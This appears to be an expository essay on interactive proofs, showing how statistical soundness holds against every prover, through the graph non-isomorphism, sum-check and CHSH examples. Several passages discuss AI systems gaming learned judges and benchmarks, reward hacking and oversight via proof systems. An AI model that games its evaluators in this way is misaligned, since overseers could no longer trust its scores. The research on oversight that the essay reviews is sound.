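# Soundness against every prover: do interactive proofs refute the claim that evidence is robust only against some adversaries?

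## What an interactive proof guarantees, and the claim it seems to refute

In an interactive proof, a verifier checks a mathematical claim by questioning a prover it does not trust. The verifier can toss coins and do a modest amount of computing. The prover tries to convince the verifier, may lie, and has unlimited computing power unless stated otherwise. After they exchange messages, the verifier accepts or rejects the claim.

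Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) introduced interactive proofs in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*. They wanted a notion of proof that covered lectures as well as books. An author has to answer every possible question in advance, while a lecturer can answer questions as they come. László Babai independently developed a similar idea the same year, with King Arthur as the verifier and Merlin as the prover. In Babai and Moran's (1988) account, Arthur distrusts Merlin despite knowing that Merlin is far more intelligent than he is.

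In an interactive proof, the verifier rejects a false claim with high probability, whatever the prover does and however much it can compute. Most other ways of checking things don't come with so broad a guarantee. Much of the thinking about security, and about tests and measurements generally, suggests that a standard of evidence is robust against some adversaries and not others, so it makes little sense to call it robust without naming the adversary. Interactive proofs look like a counterexample to this claim, which we can call adversary-relativity.

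### The definition

The verifier works on strings of symbols, so the claim must be expressible as a string. In complexity theory, a language is any set of strings, and every claim has the form "x is in L", for a string x and a language L. If L is the set of all correct multiplications, then "1234 × 5678 = 7006652" is in L, but the same string with a different last digit is not. Thaler (2022) explains in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* that claims about the output of a program also have this form. The claim "f(x) = y" means that the pair (x, y) belongs to the set of pairs for which the equation holds.

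An interactive proof system for L has a verifier V whose running time is at most polynomial in the length of x. Polynomial time is the field's usual stand-in for "feasible". The system must meet two conditions.

- Completeness: for every x in L, some prover P makes V accept x with high probability.
- Soundness: for every x not in L and every prover P\*, Pr[V accepts x after interacting with P\*] ≤ ε.

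The soundness error is the largest probability with which any allowed prover gets V to accept a false claim, and ε is an upper bound on it. Goldreich (2008), in *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, allows an error of up to 1/2 and Thaler allows 1/3, while the original definition requires the error to shrink faster than 1/nᵏ for every fixed k as the length n of the claim grows. The choice of bound hardly matters, because repeating the protocol can make the error arbitrarily small.

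The definition is strong mainly because it covers "every prover P\*". P\* can be any rule for turning the conversation so far into a next message, including rules that no physical computer could finish applying and rules written with full knowledge of V's program. Tossing its own coins doesn't help the prover either. Thaler notes that if a randomised strategy fools V with probability p, then some fixed setting of the prover's coins does at least as well. The probability is therefore only over the verifier's coins. The definition assumes no distribution over claims or provers, so nobody has to guess what a typical liar would try.

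Goldwasser and colleagues note that the verifier need not trust the prover, or even know what it is, as long as it can trust the randomness of its own coin tosses. The guarantee does assume that the verifier runs exactly the specified procedure with fresh random coins. The literature calls such a verifier honest, whether or not the prover is.

Soundness protects only against accepting a false claim. When V rejects, the claim may still be true and the prover incompetent, because completeness requires only that some prover can convince V of a true claim. A rejection therefore doesn't prove that the claim is false.

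### Telling two graphs apart

The best-known small example comes from *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1991). A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other.

To prove that two graphs are isomorphic, a prover can write down a relabelling that turns one into the other, and anyone can check it. Proving that they are *not* isomorphic is harder, because showing that one relabelling fails doesn't rule out the others, and two graphs of 30 points have about 2.7 × 10³² possible relabellings. When the paper appeared, nobody knew a general way to write a short proof of non-isomorphism, but an interactive proof takes only one question.

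Both parties start with the graphs G₀ and G₁, and the prover claims that they are not isomorphic.

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick G₀ or G₁, shuffles the labels of that graph at random, and sends the result, H, to the prover.
2. The prover replies with 0 or 1, naming the graph from which it believes H came.
3. The verifier compares the reply with the coin. If they differ, it rejects.

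If the claim is true, H is isomorphic to exactly one of the two graphs, and a prover with enough computing power can work out which one and answer correctly every time. A small example doesn't need much computing power. Let G₀ be four points in a row, joined by three lines, and let G₁ be a star, with one central point joined to the other three. Shuffling the labels doesn't change how many lines meet at each point, so the prover answers 1 if H has a point with three lines and 0 otherwise.

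Now suppose that the claim is false, and both graphs are four points in a row with the labels in a different order. There are 12 such graphs, because four labels have 24 orderings and each ordering gives the same graph as its reverse. Exactly two of the 24 shuffles turn G₀ into any given one of the 12, and the same is true of G₁. So the verifier sends each of the 12 graphs with probability 1/12 whichever way the coin fell, and H carries no information about the coin.

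The general argument is the same. If some relabelling φ turns G₀ into G₁, then every shuffle π that takes G₁ to H pairs off with exactly one shuffle that takes G₀ to H, namely φ followed by π. The two graphs therefore produce H equally often:

Pr[H | the verifier picked G₀] = Pr[H | the verifier picked G₁], and so Pr[the verifier picked G₁ | H] = 1/2.

The prover can compute its answer only from H and the two graphs it already had. None of these depends on the coin, so the prover is right half the time, however much computing power it has. The bound therefore holds without assuming that any problem is hard.

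Goldreich illustrates the same idea with a story about the Greek gods. Athena claims that nectar from the new jars tastes worse than nectar from the old ones. Zeus has a hundred glasses poured, picking the kind of jar at random for each, and Athena correctly names the source of every glass. If the two nectars had tasted alike, she would have had a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of doing so.

The verifier runs k rounds with fresh coin flips and rejects at the first wrong answer, which reduces the soundness error to 2⁻ᵏ. A false claim is accepted with probability about one in a million after 20 rounds, and about one in a trillion after 40. In the version that Goldreich and colleagues give, the verifier sends all the shuffled graphs at once and the prover answers them together, and the same error bound holds. The verifier's work stays trivial, since it only shuffles labels and compares bits.

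Interactive proofs need the small remaining chance of error to establish more than short written proofs can. Goldreich proves that if a system of this kind has no soundness error, then the true claims it handles already have short written proofs that a verifier can check without coins or conversation. A verifier that tossed no coins would also gain nothing from asking questions, because the prover could predict every question and write out the whole exchange beforehand. The chance of error can be made very small. Babai and Moran discuss a randomised test for whether a 300-digit number is prime, and observe that after 1,000 independent runs the chance of error is below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, much less than the chance of several hardware failures at once.

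The guarantee extends well beyond non-isomorphism. Every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory has an interactive proof, a theorem that complexity theorists write as IP = PSPACE.

### Evidence and its adversaries

A school might test geography with forty questions drawn from a bank of two hundred. In the first year, the scores reflect what pupils know about geography. By the third year, old papers are going round, and a pupil can get ninety-five per cent by memorising the two hundred answers without learning any geography. The test hasn't changed, but whether it measures a pupil's knowledge of geography now depends on whether that pupil prepared by studying the subject or by memorising the answers.

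This is a case of Goodhart's law, named after an economist who observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to break down once policymakers used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its familiar wording, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies it to the benchmarks that developers use to compare AI systems. A benchmark score is evidence of an ability only while the two are correlated, and training a system on data that contains the benchmark's questions weakens the correlation.

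People who work on security state their claims relative to an adversary model, which specifies what an attacker can compute, see, send and alter. Nelson (2003), in *Cryptography as a component of security*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, held that nobody can call a system secure without qualification, only "secure against a certain threat". *Security Notions*, a chapter in an online book on blockchains, makes the stronger claim that a security notion "can only cover limited attackers" and that little can be done against an omnipotent one. An interactive proof seems to refute roughly this claim, since its definition puts no computational limits on the prover.

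Adversary-relativity extends this idea from security to evidence in general. It is the claim that every evidence standard is robust only relative to some adversary model. But "relative to some adversary model" can mean two things, and one reading holds up much better than the other against the graph protocol.

On the strength reading, a strong enough optimiser beats any standard. The geography test holds until a pupil has the memory and patience to learn the whole question bank, and even a bank of two thousand questions only delays this. On the access reading, any guarantee assumes limits on what the adversary can read or change. A pupil needs no particular talent to photograph the paper on the teacher's desk the night before, or to alter the mark in the register afterwards. Locking up the paper and the register might stop this pupil, but a harder exam would not.

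*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a paper on training AI systems, comes closest to stating the strength reading when it holds that "a sufficiently strong optimizer eventually games any fixed model of correctness". It reports an experiment in which a checker picks the best of N candidate answers, so a larger N puts more pressure on the checker. When the checker was a trained model, its scores kept rising, but the true quality of the answers it picked peaked near N = 512 and had fallen to 0.10 by N = 2,048. When the checker executed the candidates, true quality rose throughout, reaching 0.83. These results support the strength reading for learned judges, but not for every checker. The paper itself exempts checks against reality, which an optimiser can predict but cannot game.

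*Odds Law* (2026), a mathematical treatment of how unreliable parts can make up a reliable whole, shows what a checker needs to withstand this kind of pressure. Let β be the probability that the checker accepts a correct answer and α the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Acceptance then multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by β/α. If whoever supplies the answers searches for wrong ones that the checker will accept, α must be the worst-case probability rather than the average. Nobody knows the worst case for most tests, but there is a theorem that gives it for the graph protocol. With 20 rounds, β is 1 and the worst-case α is 2⁻²⁰, so acceptance multiplies the odds by more than a million, and no amount of searching by the prover lowers that factor.

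The soundness error bounds how often the verifier accepts a false claim. How far to believe an accepted claim also depends on how plausible it was beforehand. If a prover offers only false claims, the verifier will accept very few of them, but every claim it accepts will be false. A soundness error of one in a million therefore doesn't mean that only one accepted claim in a million is false.

So the strength reading is false if it is meant to cover every evidence standard. The graph protocol is an evidence standard, and when the claim is false, the strongest possible optimiser passes each round with probability exactly 1/2.

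This does not affect the access reading, because a prover that could read the verifier's secret coin would answer correctly every time without looking at the graphs. Security engineers take restrictions on an adversary's access for granted. *The Internet Threat Model* gives the example that a safe for confidential papers is of little use if someone has hidden a video camera in the office and the owner takes the papers out to read them. It argues that a threat model has to list the attacks that designers will ignore as well as those they will resist, and reports that designers of Internet protocols generally assume the computers at both ends are secure. *What is security?*, a set of course notes from MIT, requires a secure system to withstand all possible attacks "within the scope of the system model", which can exclude many attacks.

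Some cases fall between the two readings. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes an agent that games a fixed evaluation system from one capable enough to degrade the evaluation itself, and conjectures, without proof, that improving the evaluation may be self-defeating in the second case. The second agent degrades the evaluation by producing work that is harder to assess, without touching the evaluator's code, so its strength gives it a kind of access. Strength would not give a prover such access in the graph protocol, because the reply is a single bit and contains nothing to obscure.

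The strength reading applies to some systems that people call proofs. Statistical soundness holds against provers with unlimited computing power. Computational soundness holds only against provers too weak to solve some problem that cryptographers assume to be hard, and a system with this weaker property is called an argument. As Thaler explains, convincing "proofs" of false statements may exist in an argument, and the verifier relies on nobody having the computing power to find one. Arguments therefore fit adversary-relativity. Statistical soundness appears to be the exception because, as Goldreich stresses, its definition places no assumptions on the prover.

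No author appears to have argued in these terms about whether soundness against every prover is an exception, but what complexity theorists and cryptographers prove and assert suggests three answers. The first is that it is a real exception, and adversary-relativity is false as a general claim. The second is that it is not an exception, because "every prover" still means every prover that can only exchange messages with a verifier that runs as specified. The third is that the guarantee holds in full but covers only part of the evidence. It applies to the string that the verifier tests, and someone with a question usually has to turn it into that string first.

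## The view that soundness against every prover is a real exception

The case for a real exception starts from the fact that mathematicians prove the bound on the soundness error by counting. In the graph protocol, when the claim is false, every graph that the verifier might send comes from G₀ exactly as often as from G₁. Intelligence, search and computing power can help a prover find a gap in a question bank or the kind of answer that a judge tends to like. But they don't help here, because the graph that the verifier sends contains no information about which of the two it came from.

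The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in 1990, is the main reason to think that soundness against every prover is more than a curiosity of one protocol for one question about graphs. Its bound also comes from counting, in this case the points at which two different polynomials can agree. The protocol leads to a proof system for every problem in PSPACE.

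### The sum-check protocol

Let g be a polynomial in v variables. The prover claims that the sum of g over all 2ᵛ ways of setting the variables to 0 or 1 is C. With 40 variables, the sum has more than a trillion terms, too many for the verifier to add. But the verifier can evaluate g at any single point, and the protocol reduces the claim about the sum to one such evaluation.

The arithmetic takes place in a finite field. The simplest kind consists of the whole numbers from 0 to q − 1, where q is prime, and each sum or product is replaced by its remainder after division by q. In the field of 101 elements, 60 + 50 is 9.

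The bound relies on one fact from school algebra, that a nonzero polynomial of degree d in one variable has at most d roots. This holds over every field. Two different polynomials of degree at most d therefore agree at no more than d points, because their difference is zero wherever they agree. For instance, two different straight lines cross at most once.

The protocol goes as follows.

1. The prover sends a polynomial p₁(X) in one variable. An honest prover gets it by leaving the first variable as X and summing g over all 0/1 values of the others.
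2. The verifier checks that the degree of p₁ is no higher than the degree of g in that variable, and that p₁(0) + p₁(1) = C. It rejects if either check fails.
3. The verifier draws a random field element r₁ and sends it to the prover. From now on the first variable equals r₁, and the prover has a smaller claim to defend, namely that g(r₁, x₂, …, xᵥ) sums to p₁(r₁) over the remaining variables.
4. The two repeat these steps for each remaining variable. At the end the verifier computes g(r₁, …, rᵥ) itself, and accepts only if the result equals the last polynomial at the last random point.

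The polynomial g = x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ over the field of 101 elements is small enough to check by hand. When each variable is 0 or 1, g is zero unless x₂ = 1, and then it equals x₁ + x₃, which takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2. The true total is therefore 4. Suppose the prover claims 5.

With X in place of x₁, the four settings of x₂ and x₃ contribute 0, 0, X and X + 1, so the honest first polynomial is 2X + 1. Its values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 3, which add up to 4. A prover that has claimed 5 can't send this polynomial, because the verifier would notice the mismatch. It has to send a linear polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 5, such as 3X + 1.

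The lines 3X + 1 and 2X + 1 cross only at X = 0. If the verifier draws r₁ = 0, the prover's false claim turns into a true one, and the prover can answer honestly from there and win. Each of the other 100 draws leaves it with another false claim to defend. The prover can move the crossing point by choosing a different line, but it can't create a second crossing, and it has to choose before it sees the draw.

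Suppose the verifier draws 7. The prover must then defend a total of 3 × 7 + 1 = 22, while the true total is 2 × 7 + 1 = 15. The table shows all three rounds for this prover, with every number reduced to its remainder after division by 101.

| Round | Total to defend | True total | Honest polynomial | Prover's polynomial | They agree only at | Verifier draws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
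| 1 | 5 | 4 | 2X + 1 | 3X + 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 2 | 22 | 15 | 15X | 20X + 1 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 100 | 49 | 10X + 70 | 20X + 40 | 3 | 50 |

After the third draw, the prover's last polynomial gives 20 × 50 + 40 = 1040, which is 30 in this field. The verifier computes g(7, 10, 50) = 70 + 500 = 570, which is 65. The two values differ, so the verifier rejects. If the last draw had been 3, both values would have been 100 and the verifier would have accepted a false claim.

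A false claim survives only if, in at least one round, the verifier draws the point where the prover's line crosses the honest one. The chance of this is at most 1/101 in each round, so it is at most 3/101 over all three, or just under 3 per cent. The best possible prover succeeds with probability 1 − (100/101)³, about 2.94 per cent. A prover can achieve this by sending a line in each round that crosses the honest one somewhere. That takes only school algebra, so unlimited computing power would not improve the prover's chance.

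The degree check in step 2 is essential. Without it, the prover could send a degree-100 polynomial that equals 2X + 1 everywhere except at 0, where it equals 2 instead of 1. Its values at 0 and 1 would add up to 5 as required, and the prover would be left with a false claim only if the verifier drew 0, which has a 1 in 101 chance.

In general, the soundness error is at most vd divided by the number of field elements, where d is the largest degree of g in any one variable. A verifier can make this bound tiny by using a larger field. With about 2⁶¹ elements, the bound for the three-variable example falls to 3/2⁶¹, or about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. For a polynomial in 40 variables with degree at most 2 in each, it is about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. In that case the verifier checks 40 short polynomials and computes g once, instead of computing it more than a trillion times to add up the terms.

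The verifier in the graph protocol had to keep its coin secret, but in the sum-check protocol the verifier announces every random number, and the prover may know everything about the verifier's program. The prover must still send each polynomial before it learns the next random number.

### From sums to everything in PSPACE

The protocol checks claims about sums of polynomials, but it applies more widely because logic can be translated into arithmetic. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then "a and b" becomes ab, "not a" becomes 1 − a, and "a or b" becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). For example, "x₂ and (x₁ or x₃)" becomes x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ − x₁x₂x₃, which is the polynomial from the worked example with one more term.

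On inputs of 0 and 1, this polynomial equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, so its sum over all such inputs is the number of ways to make the formula true. Here that number is three, because x₂ must be true along with at least one of the other two variables. The sum-check protocol lets a prover establish this number, as long as the field has more elements than the largest possible count. In a smaller field, the arithmetic could wrap around and make a wrong count equal to the right one.

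A prover can use this to show that a formula has no solutions. A prover can show that a formula has a solution by writing one down, but nobody knows a method that always gives a short written proof that all 2ᵛ candidates fail when there is none.

The translation into polynomials also explains why a few random checks are enough. Two formulas might differ on only one of a trillion inputs, and a verifier that sampled inputs made of 0s and 1s would almost certainly miss the difference. But the polynomials are also defined at all the other points of the field, and two different polynomials of low degree disagree at nearly all of them. A verifier that checks a random point is therefore very likely to catch a false claim about even one input.

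Adi Shamir extended the method to statements that alternate between "for every" and "there is". "For every y" is translated by multiplying the polynomial's values at y = 0 and y = 1, and "there is a y" by combining them with the rule for "or". For example, in the statement "for every x there is a y that differs from x", the polynomial for "x differs from y" is x + y − 2xy, which equals x when y = 0 and 1 − x when y = 1. Combining the two with the rule for "or" gives 1 − (1 − x)x, which simplifies to 1 − x + x². This equals 1 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so their product is 1 and the statement is true.

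The main difficulty already appears in this small case, where the degree in x has risen from 1 to 2. Each further quantifier can double it again, so after 50 quantifiers the polynomials could be far too long to send. The standard proof adds rounds that replace x² with x, so 1 − x + x² becomes 1. This doesn't change the polynomial's value when x is 0 or 1. For a statement of length n, the number of rounds grows roughly as n², which a polynomial-time verifier can manage.

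Computer scientists can translate any problem in PSPACE into a statement of this form, so every such problem has an interactive proof. PSPACE is a very large class because a computer with modest memory can run for an enormous time, passing through as many as 2ⁿ different states with n bits. The class contains the counting problems above and every problem whose solutions are easy to check once found, such as whether a timetable can satisfy a list of constraints. It also contains questions about who can force a win in games such as Hex, where two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. These questions have the form "there is a move such that for every reply there is a move", which is exactly the form that Shamir's method handles. But the theorem needs a full description of the computation, and it can fail when the computation consults a black box.

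Conversely, every problem that has an interactive proof is in PSPACE, because a computer with polynomial memory can calculate the exact probability that the best possible prover succeeds. It goes through the whole tree of possible conversations, averaging over the verifier's coin tosses and taking the maximum over the prover's replies. "The strongest possible adversary" is a vague phrase in most discussions of security, but in an interactive proof that adversary has a definite success rate.

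### Proofs and arguments

Much of what people call proof in computing practice is an argument, which has only computational soundness. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) defines computational soundness as security against cheating provers that run in polynomial time.

The difference between a proof and an argument often depends on how the prover commits to a value. Suppose the protocol requires the prover to fix a number m now and reveal it later. One way to do this is with a Pedersen commitment on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding them. The prover sends the point mG + rH, where G and H are public points and r is a random number that hides m. H equals kG for some number k that the prover isn't supposed to know. Finding k from G and H is the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem.

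A prover that does find k can claim that it committed to some other number m′ by announcing r′ = r + (m − m′)/k in place of r, because m′ + kr′ = m + kr. With k = 3, for example, the pair m = 5, r = 8 and the pair m′ = 2, r′ = 9 both produce the point 29G. This second way of opening the commitment exists whether or not the prover knows k, so the verifier relies on the prover being unable to find it.

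Designers accept this risk because arguments are efficient. Chen and colleagues give four protocols for a verifier that checks a long computation, two statistically sound and two computationally sound. When later steps of the computation depend on earlier answers from a black box, the statistically sound protocol for that case needs a number of rounds that grows with the depth of the computation, while one of the computationally sound protocols needs only a constant number.

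Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, point out that the proof systems used in practice, notably on blockchains, are short, non-interactive arguments. They compared the two kinds of soundness on one underlying protocol, which checks a batch of computations of the hash function BLAKE3. In the existing argument system, Flock, a cheating prover can retry offline until an attempt succeeds, so the default settings aim to make success require about 2¹²⁸ steps of work. In their own version, the verifier can return the prover to an earlier state, and a cheating prover gets only one attempt per run, which the verifier sees. An error probability of about 2⁻⁴² is therefore enough. This bound holds even against provers with unlimited computing power, provided they can't store notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't reset. The honest prover also ran almost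 twice as fast as Flock's.

A figure of 128 bits is not necessarily safer than one of 42, because the two measure different things. The 128 bits measure an amount of work, which a faster machine or a better algorithm can finish sooner, while the 42 bits measure a probability that no algorithm can change.

### What the hardness results of 2026 change

Two results from October 2026 show why this distinction matters. The first was the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the worst-case time needed to determine whether a logical formula has a solution grows exponentially with the number of variables (Cook, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, 2026). OpenAI announced on 26 October that its AI had refuted it. A day later, Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presented an algorithm that an internal Claude model had discovered, along with a version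 of the result in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The algorithm's running time is 2 to a power that grows more slowly than the number of variables n.

The immediate consequences are theoretical. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, notes that if the refutation is correct, every lower bound that assumes ETH, or its stronger version SETH, starts from a false premise. A computer has checked the result in Lean, so those bounds have lost their support. Szeider also calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is no more than an exhaustive search unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store such a formula. Running the algorithm would therefore not help an attacker break a particular system.

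Anthropic's algorithm also counts the solutions of a formula, which is closely related to what an honest prover has to do in the sum-check protocol. A faster way of counting could therefore help a prover with a true claim, in principle, but it would not help a prover with a false one, because the soundness bound holds even if the prover can count instantly.

The second result came two days after OpenAI's announcement and concerns the elliptic-curve problem directly. Guan and colleagues cite it as a reason to doubt whether oversight of AI should rest on unproven cryptographic assumptions. *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, a news item by kjfriedo on the Czech site Root.cz, reports that a group in Bochum built on the refutation of the hypothesis to compute discrete logarithms on curves over b-bit prime fields in expected time 2 to the power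 O(b/(log b)^¼). The best earlier general methods took exponential time, about 2¹²⁸ operations for P-256, a widely used 256-bit curve.

This formula doesn't give the time an attack on P-256 would take. For b = 256, the divisor (log b)^¼ is only about 1.7, taking logarithms to base 2, and the O notation omits a constant that could easily outweigh it. According to kjfriedo, the researchers give no concrete estimate of the computation needed for P-256, and nobody has publicly recovered a private key this way.

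In early December the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers. The announcement, reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), refers to recent discoveries by AI companies that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but doesn't name them. The agency lists algorithms to check, and *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) infers from that list that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Valsorda thinks larger curves and RSA may do as a stopgap, and that the main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, remain sound.

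Other readers of the same list are more cautious. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, notes that the agency had already recommended the larger curves, so it would probably have listed them even without a new attack. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, adds that the agency usually approves only one algorithm in each family, so an omitted algorithm isn't necessarily insecure. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that officials see no immediate threat. The public evidence supports real concern about some elliptic curves but is far from showing a general collapse of cryptography.

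Among proof systems, arguments that commit the prover with elliptic curves have lost some of their safety margin, and those on 256-bit curves may have lost most of it if Valsorda is right. Arguments that commit the prover with a hash function don't depend on elliptic curves, so the Bochum algorithm doesn't affect them, though a future attack on the hash function would. New algorithms don't affect statistical soundness, because the bounds of 1/2 per round in the graph protocol and 3/101 in the worked example don't depend on any problem being hard.

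Faster algorithms could at most make these protocols unnecessary. If someone found a fast way to solve every problem in PSPACE, the verifier could work out the answers without a prover, but the sum-check protocol would still be sound.

### Models that prove their own answers

The same reasoning applies when the prover is a trained AI model. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) starts with a student who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. The model scores 90 per cent on algebra benchmarks, but the student can't tell from that average whether this answer is right. The paper proposes a self-proving model, which gives an answer and then proves to a verifier, through an interactive proof, that the answer is correct.

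The verifier is a program that a person has written for one kind of question, with a proof that its soundness error is at most s. Amit and colleagues stress that this bound covers all possible provers, including ones that no neural network could represent. The chance that the verifier accepts any given wrong answer is therefore at most s however the model was trained, even if the training data was bad or the training taught the model to deceive.

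Amit and colleagues tested the idea on a small arithmetic task. Their abstract describes training a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove the result. Such a proof can be short. To show that 53 is the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, a prover can point out that 53 divides both numbers and that 212 − 159 = 53. Any number that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide their difference, so no common divisor is larger than 53. No prover, however capable, can produce a valid proof of this kind for a wrong answer.

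Soundness doesn't guarantee that the model answers correctly, or that it can give a convincing proof when it does. Amit and colleagues therefore define a second quantity, β, the probability that the verifier accepts when the question comes from some fixed distribution. The verifier accepts wrong answers with probability at most s, so the model must be correct with probability at least β − s. If β = 0.95 and s = 0.01, the model is right at least 94 per cent of the time. β is an average and may drop if the questions change, whereas the soundness bound holds for each question.

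One of their two training methods rewards the model whenever the verifier accepts. This puts direct pressure on the verifier, similar to the pressure that misled the learned judge in the best-of-N experiment in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*. But a wrong answer earns the reward with probability at most s, however long training goes on, so the model can raise its average reward above s only by getting some answers right. Training may still fail, but it can't produce a model whose wrong answers regularly pass the verifier.

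Soundness against every prover depends on the verifier being a fixed program that has been proved sound. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes guarantees that limit false acceptance for every prover strategy from those that limit only an average error over a set of tasks, and many systems that borrow the language of interactive proofs offer the second kind. In *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024), the verifier is a neural network that learns from labelled examples how to question the prover. Hammond and Adam-Day want to cover tasks for which nobody can write an exact specification, such as checking code against a loosely worded description, but no theorem covers the verifier that training produces. They prove that, for one earlier training game of this type, reaching an equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid proof system.

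Self-proving models have a narrower scope, but Amit and colleagues' theory still covers any yes-or-no question that a computer can settle with polynomial memory. The view holds that the strength reading is false for every such question. It concedes that a strong enough optimiser may beat an exam, a benchmark, a learned judge or an argument that rests on a hard problem.

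## The view that soundness still assumes something about the adversary

In the definition of soundness, "every prover" means every rule for choosing the next message. But an agent can do things that no such rule describes, such as spying on the verifier, bribing whoever records the result, or phoning a friend in the next room. The soundness bound doesn't cover an agent that does these things.

In the sum-check example, the prover claimed that a polynomial summed to 5 when the true total was 4, and the verifier's first draw was 7. If the prover had known that draw in advance, it could have sent the line 33X + 87 instead of 3X + 1. The values of this line at 0 and 1 are 87 and 120, which add up to 207, or 5 in the field of 101 elements, so it passes the verifier's check. At X = 7 the line equals 318, which is 15 in this field and matches the true total for the next round. The prover can then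 answer honestly in the remaining rounds, and the verifier will accept the false claim. Knowing the draw in advance raises the prover's chance of success from under 3 per cent to 100 per cent, with no extra computing power.

The definition of soundness sets no limit on what the attacker can compute, but it still limits what the attacker can see, send and alter. On this view, a soundness theorem is robust only relative to an adversary model, like everything else, and so fits the access reading of adversary-relativity.

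One can fairly answer that peeking at the coins breaks the rules, and that every theorem has hypotheses. Better evidence for the view comes from complexity theory itself, where researchers have obtained different theorems by changing only the provers' access to each other while keeping their computing power unlimited.

### The CHSH game

The CHSH game is named after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt. A referee, acting as the verifier, sends one random bit to Alice and another to Bob. Each replies with a bit, and the referee's two bits determine whether the replies should match.

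| Question to Alice | Question to Bob | Alice and Bob win if their answers are |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | equal |
| 0 | 1 | equal |
| 1 | 0 | equal |
| 1 | 1 | different |

Alice and Bob know the rules and can agree on any plan beforehand, but they can't talk once the questions arrive. Each must answer knowing only their own one-bit question. Let a₀ and a₁ be Alice's answers to the questions 0 and 1, and b₀ and b₁ Bob's. To win on every row of the table they need a₀ = b₀, a₀ = b₁, a₁ = b₀ and a₁ ≠ b₁. But the three equations make all four answers equal, which contradicts a₁ ≠ b₁. Every plan therefore loses on at least one of the four equally likely rows and wins at most 75 per cent of the time. Always answering 0 achieves that 75 per cent. Tossing coins doesn't help them, just as it doesn't help a single prover.

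Alice and Bob can do better if each brings one particle from an entangled pair. Measurements of the two particles are correlated in ways that no plan agreed in advance can reproduce. *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies* (Cleve, Høyer and colleagues, 2010) describes the best strategy, in which each player measures their particle at an angle that depends on the question and reports the result. Measurements at angles α and β agree with probability cos²(α − β). Alice uses 0° for question 0 and 45° for question 1, while Bob uses 22.5° and −22.5°. Their angles differ by 22.5° on the three rows where the answers should be equal, and by 67.5° on the row where they should differ. They therefore win with probability cos² 22.5°, or about 85 per cent, on every row.

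The players can't use the particles to send messages, since each player's answers look like fair coin tosses whatever question the other received. If the players can talk, they can always win. Alice tells Bob her question and answers 0, and Bob answers 1 only when both questions were 1.

To calculate the error, the referee has to know what the players share as well as whether they can talk. *Test to separate quantum theory from non-signaling theories* (2017) describes a hypothetical device, the Popescu–Rohrlich box, that would let the players win every time without carrying any message between them. A ban on messages would not exclude this box, though quantum physics does.

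Repeating the game reduces the error, but the error still depends on what the players share. If the referee plays n games at once and the players must win them all, players without entanglement succeed with probability at most about 0.809ⁿ, as Ambainis (2026) proved in *Optimal bounds on the classical value of the repeated CHSH game*. This rate is higher than 0.75 because players who receive all their questions together can coordinate their answers across games. Entangled players can win with probability 0.854ⁿ. Over 100 games that is about 1.3 in ten million, against at most 6 in ten billion for players without entanglement. A referee who assumed the players shared no entanglement would therefore understate the error by a factor of more than 200 if they did.

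Repetition also lowers the winning chances of entangled players in other games, provided they can't already win with certainty. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) recounts proving in 2016 that these chances fall at a polynomial rate, and seeing an OpenAI system prove an exponential rate a decade later.

### What two separated provers can establish

Computer scientists build proof systems on the same kind of separation. Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2020) give an example in *MIP\*=RE*. A cut sorts the points of a graph into two groups, and a line crosses the cut if its ends are in different groups. The provers claim that there is a cut that at least 90 per cent of the lines cross. The verifier knows that if this is false, no cut is crossed by more than 60 per cent of the lines.

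The verifier picks a random line and, separately for each prover, chooses one of its two ends to send. Each prover then names a group. They must name the same group if they received the same point, and different groups if they didn't. Honest provers who use the 90 per cent cut pass at least 95 per cent of the time, because half the time they receive the same point and can't fail.

If the claim is false, two provers who both use a 60 per cent cut pass 80 per cent of the time. If they use different cuts, they sometimes contradict each other about the same point, and Ji and colleagues show that no strategy passes more than 90 per cent of the time. Their argument requires each prover's answer to depend only on its own point. Provers who can compare questions can pass every time on any graph by naming the same group for the same point and different groups for different points.

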